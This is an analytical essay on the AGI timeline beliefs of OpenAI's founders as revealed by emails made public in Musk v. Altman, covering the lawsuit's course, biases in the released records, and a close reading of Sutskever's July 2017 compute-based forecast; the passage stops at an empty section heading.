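# What OpenAI's founders privately believed about when AGI would arrive: the evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

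## The lawsuit and how the private records became public

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit about the origins of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company and two of his co-founders for turning it into a business, and in May 2026 he lost. During the case, the two sides made public many emails, text messages and private notes from OpenAI's first years. Most concern money and control, but in some the founders told one another how soon they thought artificial general intelligence might arrive and who they feared would build it first.

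Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of task, but definitions vary. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) calls it "a better-than-human form of AI". OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders' emails are less precise. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote of "full human level AI" in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. By July 2017 he was writing "AGI", and he defined neither phrase. This matters when comparing timelines, or estimates of when AGI will be built, because two people who name the same year may mean different kinds of AI.

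Six people recur in the records:

- Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave OpenAI $38 million and was its co-chair until February 2018. He founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.
- Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. When it began he ran Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups that appears in the emails as "YC".
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came from the payments company Stripe and handled much of the early recruiting and planning.
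- Ilya Sutskever came from Google. As a graduate student he had worked on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that persuaded much of the field to take neural networks seriously.
- Shivon Zilis carried messages between Musk and the others. She later sat on OpenAI's board, and Fortune (2025) describes her as someone who has helped to run several of Musk's businesses and is the mother of four of his children. She joined the lawsuit on his side.
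- Andrej Karpathy was one of OpenAI's first researchers. He moved to Tesla in 2017 to lead its work on AI for driving, and kept sending Musk his views on the state of the field.

### The course of the case

Musk first sued in a San Francisco state court on 29 February 2024. His complaint accused OpenAI of breaking a "Founding Agreement" to stay nonprofit and share its work openly. It also alleged that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was already AGI. OpenAI replied that no founding agreement existed, TechInformed reported. Musk moved to withdraw the case on 11 June, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Elon Musk Drops Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2024), one day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. He withdrew it "without prejudice", which left him free to sue again.

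He did so within two months, filing a new suit on 5 August 2024 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers presided. He later added Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, as a defendant. In April 2025 the judge set a trial for the following spring and put Musk's antitrust claims on hold indefinitely (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). OpenAI tried to end the case before it reached a jury, arguing in an October 2025 motion, among other things, that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing (OpenAI, 2025). On 15 January 2026 the judge rejected OpenAI's and Microsoft's attempts to avoid a trial and sent the case to a jury (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

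In late April, before the trial opened, Musk dropped his fraud claims (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). His two main remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He alleged that OpenAI had diverted money and assets given for a charitable purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had profited unfairly from the change. Both sides had also accepted the judge's proposal that the jury should only advise her (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*).

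The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree that Musk had sued too late. They accepted OpenAI's defence that any harm he complained of had happened before certain cut-off dates, which The American Bazaar lists as 5 August 2021 for the first count, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. AP reported that Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jurors' finding as the court's own. She dismissed the claims that day.

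The court never decided whether OpenAI's founders had made Musk a promise or broken one, because the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The verdict has even less to do with what anyone believed about AGI. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety or arguing about it at length, and would not let the lawyers respond when jurors asked about it. The lawyers therefore lost one natural opportunity to question the founders about how close they had thought dangerous machines were.

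Musk complained that he had lost "just on a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the judge hinted an appeal would be hard because the date the deadline ran out was a question of fact. On 26 May, Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase on the antitrust claims, according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. The status of the appeal in December 2026 is unclear.

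### How the documents came out

OpenAI released the first records in March 2024, within days of the state complaint, in a blog post that included a few old emails, one of them sent by Musk in 2018. OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had known about the for-profit plan and supported it. In November 2024 Musk's lawyers responded with much more correspondence, attached to a revised complaint in the federal case as exhibits (documents that a party files with the court or shows at trial as evidence). OpenAI responded on 13 December 2024 with the post already quoted, a chronology from 2015 to 2023 that includes long emails and screenshots of text messages. OpenAI wrote its own headings for this material, one of which begins "Elon demanded majority equity, absolute control".

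For these early releases, each side could rely mostly on its own email. Discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents, then brought in papers that Musk had never received, including Brockman's personal journal. Lawyers quoted from this material in their filings, and parts of it reached the public with passages missing. OpenAI's October 2025 motion, for instance, circulates in redacted form.

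The last batch of records became public during the trial. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) limited both sides to documents on a list filed beforehand. It also required them to get the judge's express permission before showing jurors any exhibit that she had not admitted and the parties had not agreed was admissible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported hundreds of pieces of evidence at the trial. They came out a few at a time, and journalists collected them in running lists such as The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

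The public record of the spoken testimony is less complete. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California offered the public live audio starting on 4 May (*Musk v. Altman trial*, 2026). Musk had finished three days of testimony on 30 April, so people outside the courtroom depend on transcripts and reporters' notes for what he said.

### What the selection does to the evidence

The old emails have a major advantage over the 2026 testimony because they were written before anyone knew how the technology would turn out and years before there was a lawsuit to win. By the time of the trial, every founder who testified had a stake in the case. In a pretrial ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) admitted evidence about xAI because Musk's credibility and "potential financial incentives" were at issue. Brockman testified that his share of OpenAI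 was worth about $30 billion.

But lawyers chose which emails the public would see, and chose them to win an argument about corporate structure. In closing, one of OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that "all the documents corroborate" Altman and none corroborated Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. After attending the first two weeks of the trial, a reporter wrote in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) that no "smoking-gun document" had yet appeared on either side.

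Neither side needed to show that the founders had expected AGI early or late, so neither had much motive to pick emails for the forecasts in them. Sutskever's long email of July 2017 contains a detailed forecast, but OpenAI published it under a heading about needing billions of dollars for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Still, people who ask for money usually stress urgency, so a collection that grew out of a funding dispute probably contains more talk of urgency than a random sample of the founders' mail would.

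The emails' audience biases the evidence in the same direction. Musk sent or received every email from 2015 to 2018 in OpenAI's December post. He was paying for much of the laboratory and had told the others more than once how much he feared losing to Google. In the July 2017 email, Sutskever made a forecast and asked for the laboratory's stock of GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, to grow from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. He may have fully believed the forecast, but he was also trying to win support for his request. Messages that he, Brockman and Altman sent one another without copying Musk would be better evidence of their private beliefs. The papers from discovery matter because the post contains almost no such messages.

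Much of what the founders said to each other was also never written down. On 13 July 2017 Brockman met Musk to discuss chips and a possible merger with a hardware company, and the post documents the meeting with a text message Brockman sent Zilis that evening to sum it up. A week later Musk wrote that he had "a tentative game plan" and wanted to go through it at the weekend. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he had thoughts on fundraising and hardware but would "prefer not to put either of those in email". OpenAI also claims in the post that Musk said on one call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, but it provides no note or recording to support this. A founder who never wrote down a date for AGI may therefore well have given one aloud.

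Parts of the records are blacked out, and some of the gaps may hide evidence of what the founders expected. In February 2016 Musk told Sutskever his idea for building AI, which was to link together a large number of neural networks, and OpenAI blacked out what comes directly after it. Sutskever's email of July 2017 ends in several blacked-out blocks. In Altman's update of December 2018, the gap falls between a sentence about fast progress on language and one about what he hoped the same method would do next, which is where a reader would look for an expectation about language models. The redactions are also inconsistent. Musk wrote in December 2018 that humanity's future was in one person's hands, and OpenAI removed that person's name. But it left in "Demis", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, in a letter of September 2017 that raises the danger of an "AGI dictatorship".

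The wording of the surviving emails can also differ between copies. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a letter headed "Honest Thoughts", in which they drew back from a deal they had been about to make. OpenAI's post says they had been considering their final commitment "(even the non-solicit agreement)", while the compilation of the emails on the web forum LessWrong has "given the non-solicit agreement". In the first version the non-solicit agreement, a promise not to recruit the other side's staff, was part of what the two men were about to commit to, and in the second it was a background condition. The times also look unreliable, since OpenAI's post gives 2:17 p.m. for two replies from Musk and one from Altman. These discrepancies don't change what anyone thought about AGI, but a "might" or an "at least" can change the meaning of a forecast, so any argument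 that depends on such a word is worth checking against the court exhibit.

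## Brief statements about timing in the emails, 2015 to 2018

The published emails contain one long forecast of AGI, a memo Sutskever sent in July 2017. The founders' other known remarks about timing in these years are short, often a sentence or two in a message about hiring or money. In these remarks, only Musk in February 2016 and Brockman in January 2018 gave a number of years for AGI, and neither named a year when he expected it.

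| Date | Author | Reader | Claim | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman | Musk | Stopping humanity from developing AI is almost certainly impossible | None |
| 24 June 2015 | Altman | Musk | The new laboratory's mission would be to create the first general AI | None |
| November 2015 | Musk | Altman | AI is potentially the biggest "near-term" existential threat | None |
| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever | Musk, Altman, Brockman | OpenAI should share less as it gets closer to building AI | None |
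| 19 February 2016 | Musk | Sutskever, Brockman, Altman | DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" likely passes 10% in two to three years | 2018 or 2019 for the 10% chance; none for AGI itself |
| 19 February 2016 | Sutskever | Musk, Brockman, Altman | Researchers still lack key ideas and have several problems to solve | None |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | Musk, Brockman | Memo, "The business of building AGI" | Several |
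| 21 July 2017 | Brockman | Musk, Sutskever | OpenAI's work should at some point become a government project | None |
| 31 January 2018 | Brockman | Musk, Sutskever, Altman, Zilis | He and Sutskever can convince reputable people that AGI can happen within ten years | 2028 at the latest |
| 23 April 2018 | Zilis | Musk | Some OpenAI staff worry that AGI is nearer than they had thought | None |

### Altman and Musk in 2015

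Altman first raised the idea that became OpenAI in an email to Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a post in the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces it from the court file. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and guessed that it could recruit many of the top 50 or so people. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

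Altman was confident that AI would come, but he didn't say when. He didn't define AI either, though he must have meant something well beyond the software that companies were already selling under that name. His worry about Google narrows the possible dates a little, because a new laboratory could hope to beat Google only if the goal was still some years off, and few people would race for something a century away. He used the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, to introduce his ideas about recruitment, pay and ownership, so it is weak evidence that he expected AI within a few years.

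Altman was more specific about the goal a month later, in a numbered proposal he sent Musk on 24 June (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). In the first point, he gave the lab the mission of building "the first general AI", which would serve "individual empowerment". He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

"General AI" is close to what the founders later called AGI, so this email shows their goal. It doesn't forecast when they would reach it, and people sometimes found laboratories to pursue goals they expect to take decades. Altman also proposed holding back a public letter about regulation until the laboratory was running, so he evidently did not think a few months' delay mattered much. In October he asked Musk about donating a further $30 million over the next five years, according to The Verge, and proposed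 a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. He wanted safeguards from the start, but a careful founder might want them whether the danger was three years away or thirty.

Musk came closer to a statement about time in November 2015. He told Altman that he would give the laboratory as much of his time as was useful, even if SpaceX and Tesla suffered somewhat, and would publicly admit his involvement. He reasoned that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", then "action should follow belief". An existential threat is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. "Near-term" is vague for threats of this kind, because someone comparing AI with asteroid strikes could call fifty years near. "Potentially" adds doubt about whether AI was the biggest such threat, but doesn't clarify the timing.

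The sentence is better evidence of how seriously Musk took the danger than of when he expected it, and what he did afterwards gives some reason for caution even about how seriously he took it. In July 2016 he told his money manager, Jared Birchall, that he had had "very little bandwidth to think about the company", meaning OpenAI. A busy man can neglect something he thinks urgent, but it is hard to believe that the previous November he had expected the danger within months.

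In the first days of 2016, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI ought to "start being less open" once it was nearer to building AI. He was replying to Musk, who had forwarded a message from Hassabis objecting to the founders' enthusiasm for publishing AI openly. Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term and "possibly medium term", mainly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup." Sutskever was clearly assuming that OpenAI would be able to tell when it was getting close, and that this would not happen in the short term, but he did not say how long the short or medium term was.

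### The exchange of 19 February 2016

Musk wrote the first known message with numbers in it just after midnight on 19 February 2016, ten weeks after OpenAI was announced. He sent it to Sutskever and copied Brockman and Altman. He seems to have been answering an earlier email that OpenAI did not publish, since the subject line is "Re: Followup thoughts" and he agreed that rushing to hire weak people would do no good.

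He wondered why AI researchers were "taking this long to figure out concepts", which did not sound "super hard" to him, and suggested linking many neural networks. "The probability of DeepMind creating a deep mind increases every year," he wrote. Maybe it would not "get past 50% in 2 to 3 years", but it "likely moves past 10%". He said this did not sound crazy given DeepMind's resources, and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. He therefore wanted OpenAI to find the best people in the world, do whatever it took to hire them and work with "a high sense of urgency". He also wanted a result within six to nine months that was significant enough to make talented researchers take notice, though it didn't have to be a "whopper breakthrough".

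Sutskever replied that morning with three points. The first was that solving "concepts" would not be enough to produce AI. Researchers would also have to solve unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), transfer learning (applying what a system learned on one task to another) and lifetime learning (continuing to learn over a long period). They were also "doing pretty badly with language right now". He thought there might be significant progress on all of this in the coming years, but said researchers still had more than one problem to solve before reaching "full human level AI".

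His second point was that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". He added in brackets that computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell. He wrote that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of computers were "very worth getting" but played "a less important role".

Finally, he turned to Musk's deadline. He said OpenAI would achieve a "conventionally significant result" in six to nine months, simply because its people were very good. A result that changed the field would be harder, riskier and take longer, he said, but he had "a not unreasonable plan for that as well".

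It is hard to say what Musk's percentages measure. The most natural interpretation is that he was estimating the chance that DeepMind would have succeeded by early 2018 or early 2019. He put that chance above 10% and perhaps below 50%. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of success is the same every year. A 10% chance over three years is then about 3.5% a year, and DeepMind's overall chance would take nearly 20 years to reach one half. With a 50% chance over three years, it would get there in 2019. So Musk could have written this sentence if he thought DeepMind would probably succeed by 2019, or if he thought it would more likely take until about 2035. His remark that the probability rises every year would bring the later date forward, but he didn't say how fast it was rising.

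He may instead have meant the chance of success within a single year, which fits the phrase "increases every year" quite well. In that case, by 2018 or 2019 DeepMind would have had more than a 10% chance of succeeding in the next twelve months. If the yearly chance then stayed at 10%, success would become more likely than not after about seven more years, in 2025 or 2026.

Musk could also have meant that within two or three years an observer would give DeepMind more than a 10% chance of *ever* building such a machine. "Moves past 10%" sounds a bit like the way people following a contest often describe a competitor's odds changing as news comes in. On this reading, he was judging how strong a contender DeepMind was becoming and gave no timeline for AGI.

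Musk never explained his pun, "a deep mind". Sutskever replied in terms of human-level AI, so he presumably took the phrase to mean that, and he was better placed to know than anyone reading the exchange now. If he was right, and Musk was giving DeepMind's chance of success by a certain date, Musk must have thought the chance of anyone building human-level AI by then was at least as high, since DeepMind was only one of the laboratories trying.

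Musk may also have set the figure high on purpose. He stated his rule about overestimating competitors immediately after giving the figure, and in December 2018 he told Altman to "always overestimate competitors". A person who follows that rule will plan around a higher probability than he believes is accurate. The exchange shows that in early 2016 Musk took the possibility of DeepMind succeeding within about three years seriously enough to plan for it, but not that he expected it.

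Musk's funding commitment is only weak evidence that he believed this forecast. The Verge reports that in an email chain that began the same month, he agreed to give OpenAI $20 million a year for the next three years, with Altman contributing $10 million a year and other donors $5 million. The three years match the period in the forecast, but donors often commit money for three years.

Sutskever neither accepted nor disputed the 10%. His list of unsolved problems is compatible with a one in ten chance of solving them in three years, and he may have seen no point in arguing over a number. But he did reject the premise that had made the task sound easy. Musk was OpenAI's main donor and was asking for urgency, so Sutskever had good reason to encourage him. He instead told Musk that the problem was harder than Musk supposed, so his caution probably reflects what he thought. That caution was limited,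 though, because he also told Musk that top people mattered most, and OpenAI was trying to hire them.

His view of the bottleneck may also explain why he gave no date. It is hard to predict when someone will find a missing idea, but people can measure the growth of computing power and project it forward. By the July 2017 memo, Sutskever had made hardware central to his argument and was willing to give timelines in years.

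### Brockman's ten years

Nine days after that memo, Brockman sent Musk a short plan in which OpenAI would remain a research nonprofit through the end of 2017, become a for-profit company doing research and hardware in 2018, and then become a "Government project (when: ??)". Brockman didn't explain in the published part of the email why the government would take over, and a long redaction follows. If he expected it to happen when the technology became too powerful for a private company, the question marks mean he didn't know when that would be. He may just as well have been unsure about the politics.

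Brockman's better-known remark about timing comes from a much longer email, sent late on 31 January 2018. That afternoon Musk had told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He had also threatened to reduce his involvement to nearly nothing unless things changed. Brockman replied with a case for a major expansion of OpenAI, and under the heading "Fundraising" he listed what he had learned from talking to possible backers. He wrote first that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI "can really happen in the next ≤10 years", and then that these people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

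Taken literally, the period ends in January 2028, still more than a year away in December 2026. But Brockman wrote that AGI *can* happen in that time, not that it will. He gave no probability or most likely year, and his statement is consistent with believing that the chance of AGI within ten years was 5% or 95%. The word "really" suggests that he meant a realistic possibility and not just a logical one, and the "≤" allows for a much earlier arrival.

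He was also reporting other people's reactions. His claim that reputable people came away persuaded is evidence of what his listeners thought and how well he and Sutskever made the case. It is unclear who the listeners were, or whether they left thinking AGI was likely or merely possible. They had agreed to discuss funding an AI laboratory, so they were probably more open to the idea than most people.

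It is harder to tell how the ten-year figure compared with Brockman's own view. He might have privately guessed fifteen or twenty years and shortened it to make the laboratory sound exciting. Or he might have expected AGI much sooner and chosen ten years because it was the shortest timeline a cautious investor would accept. People trying to win over sceptics often understate their beliefs, and Sutskever's memo from the previous summer makes the second explanation at least as plausible as the first.

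Other parts of the same email are better evidence of Brockman's own views, because there he was speaking for himself and his colleagues. He expected OpenAI's mission to become a growing advantage "as AGI grows near". He wrote that OpenAI had "a credible path" based on self-play, in which an AI improves by competing against copies of itself. He described the remaining limitations of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as "small but finite" in number. He also believed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years, by early 2021.

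Brockman gave that last claim a firmer date than anything he wrote about AGI. The date suggests he thought the whole problem could be solved in the foreseeable future, but not necessarily that he expected AGI in 2021, since a laboratory can try to solve safety long before it needs the answer. His hiring plan, which had OpenAI growing from 100 people at the end of 2018 to 900 at the end of 2020, points to the same view. But he was still trying to persuade a donor who was close to walking away, so he had reason to sound optimistic. The email suggests that he thought AGI by 2028 was a serious possibility and was comfortable telling investors so, but it doesn't show whether he thought it was probable.

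About an hour later, Karpathy wrote to Musk that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla, because he could see nothing else with the potential to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade". He too was thinking ten years ahead, but about money, and he named no date for AGI. Still, his plan depended on building a self-driving system in two or three years and then selling a lot of cars, which would have made little sense if he had thought Google was about to build AGI.

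### Zilis's report of April 2018

The last of these remarks is about people at OpenAI who were not part of the email exchanges. On 23 April 2018, after a conversation with Altman, Zilis sent Musk notes on OpenAI. Under "Tech" she wrote that work on the five-against-five version of Dota 2, a competitive video game that OpenAI was using as a research test, was "looking better than anticipated". OpenAI's system had already beaten top players at the simpler one-against-one version. Zilis added that the sharp rise in performance was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would come "sooner than they'd thought before".

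An update that Sutskever sent in June 2017, which OpenAI published with the other emails, partly explains why progress in a video game could change someone's estimate of when AGI would arrive. One of its headings described self-play as "a key path to AGI". He reasoned that an AI playing against its equals always faces an opponent of exactly the right difficulty and can win only by outsmarting it, so it has to keep becoming more intelligent, "without bound". He also warned that the five-a-side game would need experiments at least ten times larger than the ones OpenAI was then running. If the five-a-side game was now going better than expected, staff who accepted his reasoning had some grounds for thinking that the same method would take them further and faster than they had planned.

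The Dota system did improve. Before that year's Dota world championship in August, OpenAI told Congress in written testimony that its five-player system had reached a semi-professional level. Conclusions about AGI drawn from Dota were much less certain, because they depended on whether a method that worked in a game with clear rules and a winner would also work outside it.

The report is at best second-hand evidence of what people believed. Altman was presumably describing what he had heard from staff or noticed among them, and Zilis summarised his account for Musk. She may even have heard about the worry from someone else, because she introduced the Dota news with "Says", which must refer to Altman, but wrote "apparently" in the sentence about the worry and did not attribute it to anyone. It is unclear how many people were worried, whether they included Sutskever or Brockman, and who first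 used the phrase "timeline to AGI". She also did not record what the old estimate was or how far it had moved. Her description would fit a researcher who had gone from fifty years to forty or one who had gone from ten years to five.

Still, it deserves some weight. Zilis was writing at the time, and reporting accurately to Musk was a large part of her role, which she kept until 2023 according to trial evidence described in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In February 2018 she asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing", and he told her to. She also mentioned in the April email that he was tentatively due to speak to Altman on Tuesday, so he could have checked anything that sounded wrong.

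Altman's motives are a bigger problem. He was raising money and had reason to want Musk's good opinion, and a story about researchers alarmed by their own success would have made OpenAI look stronger, particularly to Musk, who had just written it off. But this is also the only one of the short remarks about what ordinary staff expected, and as far as anyone knows, they were not asking Musk for anything. The remark attracted little notice at the trial. The Verge described the thread's news about funding and the board but left out the line about Dota, and it did not mark the thread, Exhibit 233, as one of the most important exhibits.

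Zilis did not report whether Altman shared the worry. Four months later, Altman told Musk that he would probably take no equity in the new company, but might want some if it turned out that OpenAI would not build AGI but would build "something valuable" instead. Evidently he still thought OpenAI might fail to build AGI, though he could also have believed that if it did succeed, it would do so sooner than he had once expected.

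## Sutskever's forecast of July 2017

Sutskever's memo of 12 July 2017 to Musk and Brockman, "The business of building AGI", contains the only forecast in the founders' published correspondence that derives dates from stated assumptions. He thought computers might be powerful enough for AGI in as little as four years, and that researchers would then need two to four more years to find the right algorithm, which gives 2023 to 2025. Those are the earliest dates his argument allows, and they depend on several conditions. He never named the year in which he thought AGI was most likely to arrive.

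### The June update

Sutskever had made much of the technical case a month earlier, in the 12 June update that OpenAI published. He explained that a laboratory can use a large cluster of computers either to run many separate experiments at once or to finish one big experiment quickly. He attributed 95% of progress to the second use but gave no measurements, so the figure is best taken as a strong opinion.

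Until recently, Sutskever wrote, a big cluster had let a laboratory run more experiments but not larger ones, so a university group could still compete with Google. Then several teams worked out how to combine hundreds of GPUs and hundreds of ordinary processors on a single experiment. A researcher could now run an experiment 100 times larger than one machine could handle, in about the same time. He estimated that the smallest cluster that would keep a laboratory competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

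OpenAI had run into this problem in its work on Dota 2. Each experiment on the one-on-one version of the game already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the neural networks were extremely small. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs within one or two months, and wrote that OpenAI could not complete its projects "even in theory" without them. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure compute was not a constraint.

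The update also explains why Sutskever expected more compute to produce general intelligence and not just better game players. Most AI systems at the time learned from data that people had collected, which limited how much they could learn. In self-play, the competing copies generate their own training data, so a laboratory with more computers has more to train on. Sutskever described this as getting "something out of nothing", because the best strategy for a game with simple rules can be immensely complex. If he was right, a laboratory could build more intelligent systems by buying more hardware.

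His evidence was weaker than the theory. OpenAI was training simulated robots to wrestle, hoping they would become dexterous, and was trying to get groups of AIs to invent a language, which he called "still work in progress". A separate project on learning new games rapidly came closest to testing whether skill at one task would carry over to another, as AGI would require. On that project, he admitted that "we're not where we want to be".

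### How the argument works

The July memo starts with AI's reputation for difficulty. People usually decide that a problem is hard because clever researchers have failed at it for a long time. Sutskever thought this was a mistake in the case of AI, because the past five years had shown that neural networks, among the field's earliest and simplest ideas, had been right all along and had needed modern hardware to work. If the earlier attempts all lacked adequate hardware, their failure is weak evidence about what will happen once researchers have it. This is a fair reply to someone who expects AGI to take a century because the first sixty years of research didn't produce it, but it gives no reason to expect AGI early.

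Sutskever then claimed that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He put this down to human psychology. When an experiment takes longer, the researcher can't keep all the details in mind or improve the design from one attempt to the next. When it takes less time, the researcher simply uses a bigger model. The largest model a laboratory can train in about a week and a half therefore limits what it can discover, and faster hardware raises that limit.

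The rule holds only roughly. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a study from May 2018, gives training times for nine well-known systems, ranging from 4 to 30 days. The median is 10 days, but only two systems fall between 7 and 10. AlexNet took five or six days. The argument would still hold with a range of 4 to 30 days, since it depends only on researchers being unwilling to wait many months for each result.

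The third step, taken from the June update, was that many GPUs could now speed up a single experiment. Sutskever had good evidence for this. A month before the memo, Facebook's researchers had reported in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) that they could train a standard image-recognition network in one hour on 256 GPUs. Going from 8 GPUs to 256, they kept about 90% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given them. Each GPU needs a reasonable amount of work at every step, so a larger cluster has to process more images before each adjustment to the network, and past a certain point this had made training go wrong. The Facebook team found that they could prevent this by increasing the size of the adjustments in proportion to the number of images, after starting with smaller ones.

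Others soon went further. *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (November 2017) describes training the same network to 74.9% accuracy in 15 minutes on 1,024 GPUs. Its comparison table includes an earlier run that took 29 hours on 8 GPUs of the same type and reached 75.3%. So 128 times as many of the same chips trained the network about 116 times as fast, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Sutskever also cited a project in which Google had used about 100 times the usual amount of compute to improve the design of a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. Researchers normally did this design work by hand. He mentioned the example only briefly, but it was probably his best evidence that compute could replace human ideas.

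He did not think compute was enough, however. OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas", which he put as questions:

- How can a system use what it understands about one thing to learn another, going from counting to multiplication and then to word problems?
- How can researchers build systems that are curious?
- How can they train a system to discover the deep causes of things, as a scientist does?
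- How can a system adapt to situations unlike those in its training, for instance by applying familiar concepts in unfamiliar circumstances?

Despite these large gaps, Sutskever expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days. He thought history supported this, and compared the situation with physics, where physicists with a big enough particle accelerator would quickly learn how the universe works.

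His last assumption, which he saw "good reason to believe", was that hardware for deep learning would become ten times faster each year for the next four or five years. Neural networks, like brains, do many simple things at the same time, and companies were designing chips to exploit that. He expected the speedup to come from these designs rather than from smaller transistors or faster clocks.

### The arithmetic and the dates

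The table compares growth of ten times a year with the more familiar doubling every two years, both starting in July 2017.

| July of | Speed at ten times a year | Speed at a doubling every two years | What Sutskever expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2018 | 10 | 1.4 | |
| 2019 | 100 | 2 | |
| 2020 | 1,000 | 2.8 | Robotics solved, an old conjecture proved, programming contests won and convincing chatbots |
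| 2021 | 10,000 | 4 | Earliest date for overnight experiments large enough for AGI |
| 2022 | 100,000 | 5.7 | Fast growth ends, if it lasts five years |
| 2023 to 2025 | no forecast | 8 to 16 | Algorithm found, if the hardware arrived in 2021 |

After four years, hardware improving at the fast rate would be 2,500 times as fast as hardware improving at the slow rate, and after five years nearly 18,000 times as fast. The forecast depends almost entirely on this difference. At the slow rate, hardware would take more than 26 years to become 10,000 times faster, and the earliest date for AGI-sized experiments would move from 2021 to about 2044.

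Sutskever wrote that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment would use so much compute that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI, given the right algorithm". He expected that finding the algorithm would take two to four further years of experiments at that scale, in a simulation where many AIs competed with one another.

Sutskever expressed more confidence in the second half of this forecast than in the first. "In as little as" makes four years the minimum, and he gave no maximum. "An actual chance" could mean 5% or 50%, and it depends on somebody already having the algorithm. But he wrote without qualification that its discovery by researchers "will actually happen" within two to four years. If the hardware came in 2024 instead of 2021, the same reasoning would give 2026 to 2028.

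Sutskever could have written this sentence while thinking AGI by 2025 unlikely. Suppose, to use invented figures, that he privately gave the hardware a 30% chance of arriving by mid-2021, and the search, once it began, an 80% chance of succeeding within four years. The chance of AGI by this route by mid-2025 would then be 24%. He could also have thought AGI by 2025 more likely than not, but someone who thought the chance was 1% would hardly have put the dates in a plan for the laboratory.

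The date also depends on the word "overnight". A run of 7 to 10 days has 14 to 20 times as many hours as a 12-hour night. With hardware improving tenfold a year, a laboratory could have done the same amount of computing in a 7-to-10-day run about 14 to 16 months earlier, in the spring of 2020. By Sutskever's own rule, AGI-sized experiments would have come within reach then. He may have been using "overnight" loosely, or he may have wanted enough compute for many attempts. In two to four years, a team could run roughly 700 to 1,500 overnight experiments one after another, but only about 70 to 210 of the longer ones.

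A larger gap in the calculation is that Sutskever wrote how fast hardware would grow but not how much of it AGI would need. Without that amount, nobody can work out when AGI would arrive. He may have had the computing power of the human brain in mind. In May 2026 he testified that OpenAI had needed "a lot of dollars" to build a computer as big as the human brain, according to the trial report *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. But he said this nearly nine years after the forecast, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary so widely that the choice of estimate could move the date by many years.

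### Faster chips or more of them

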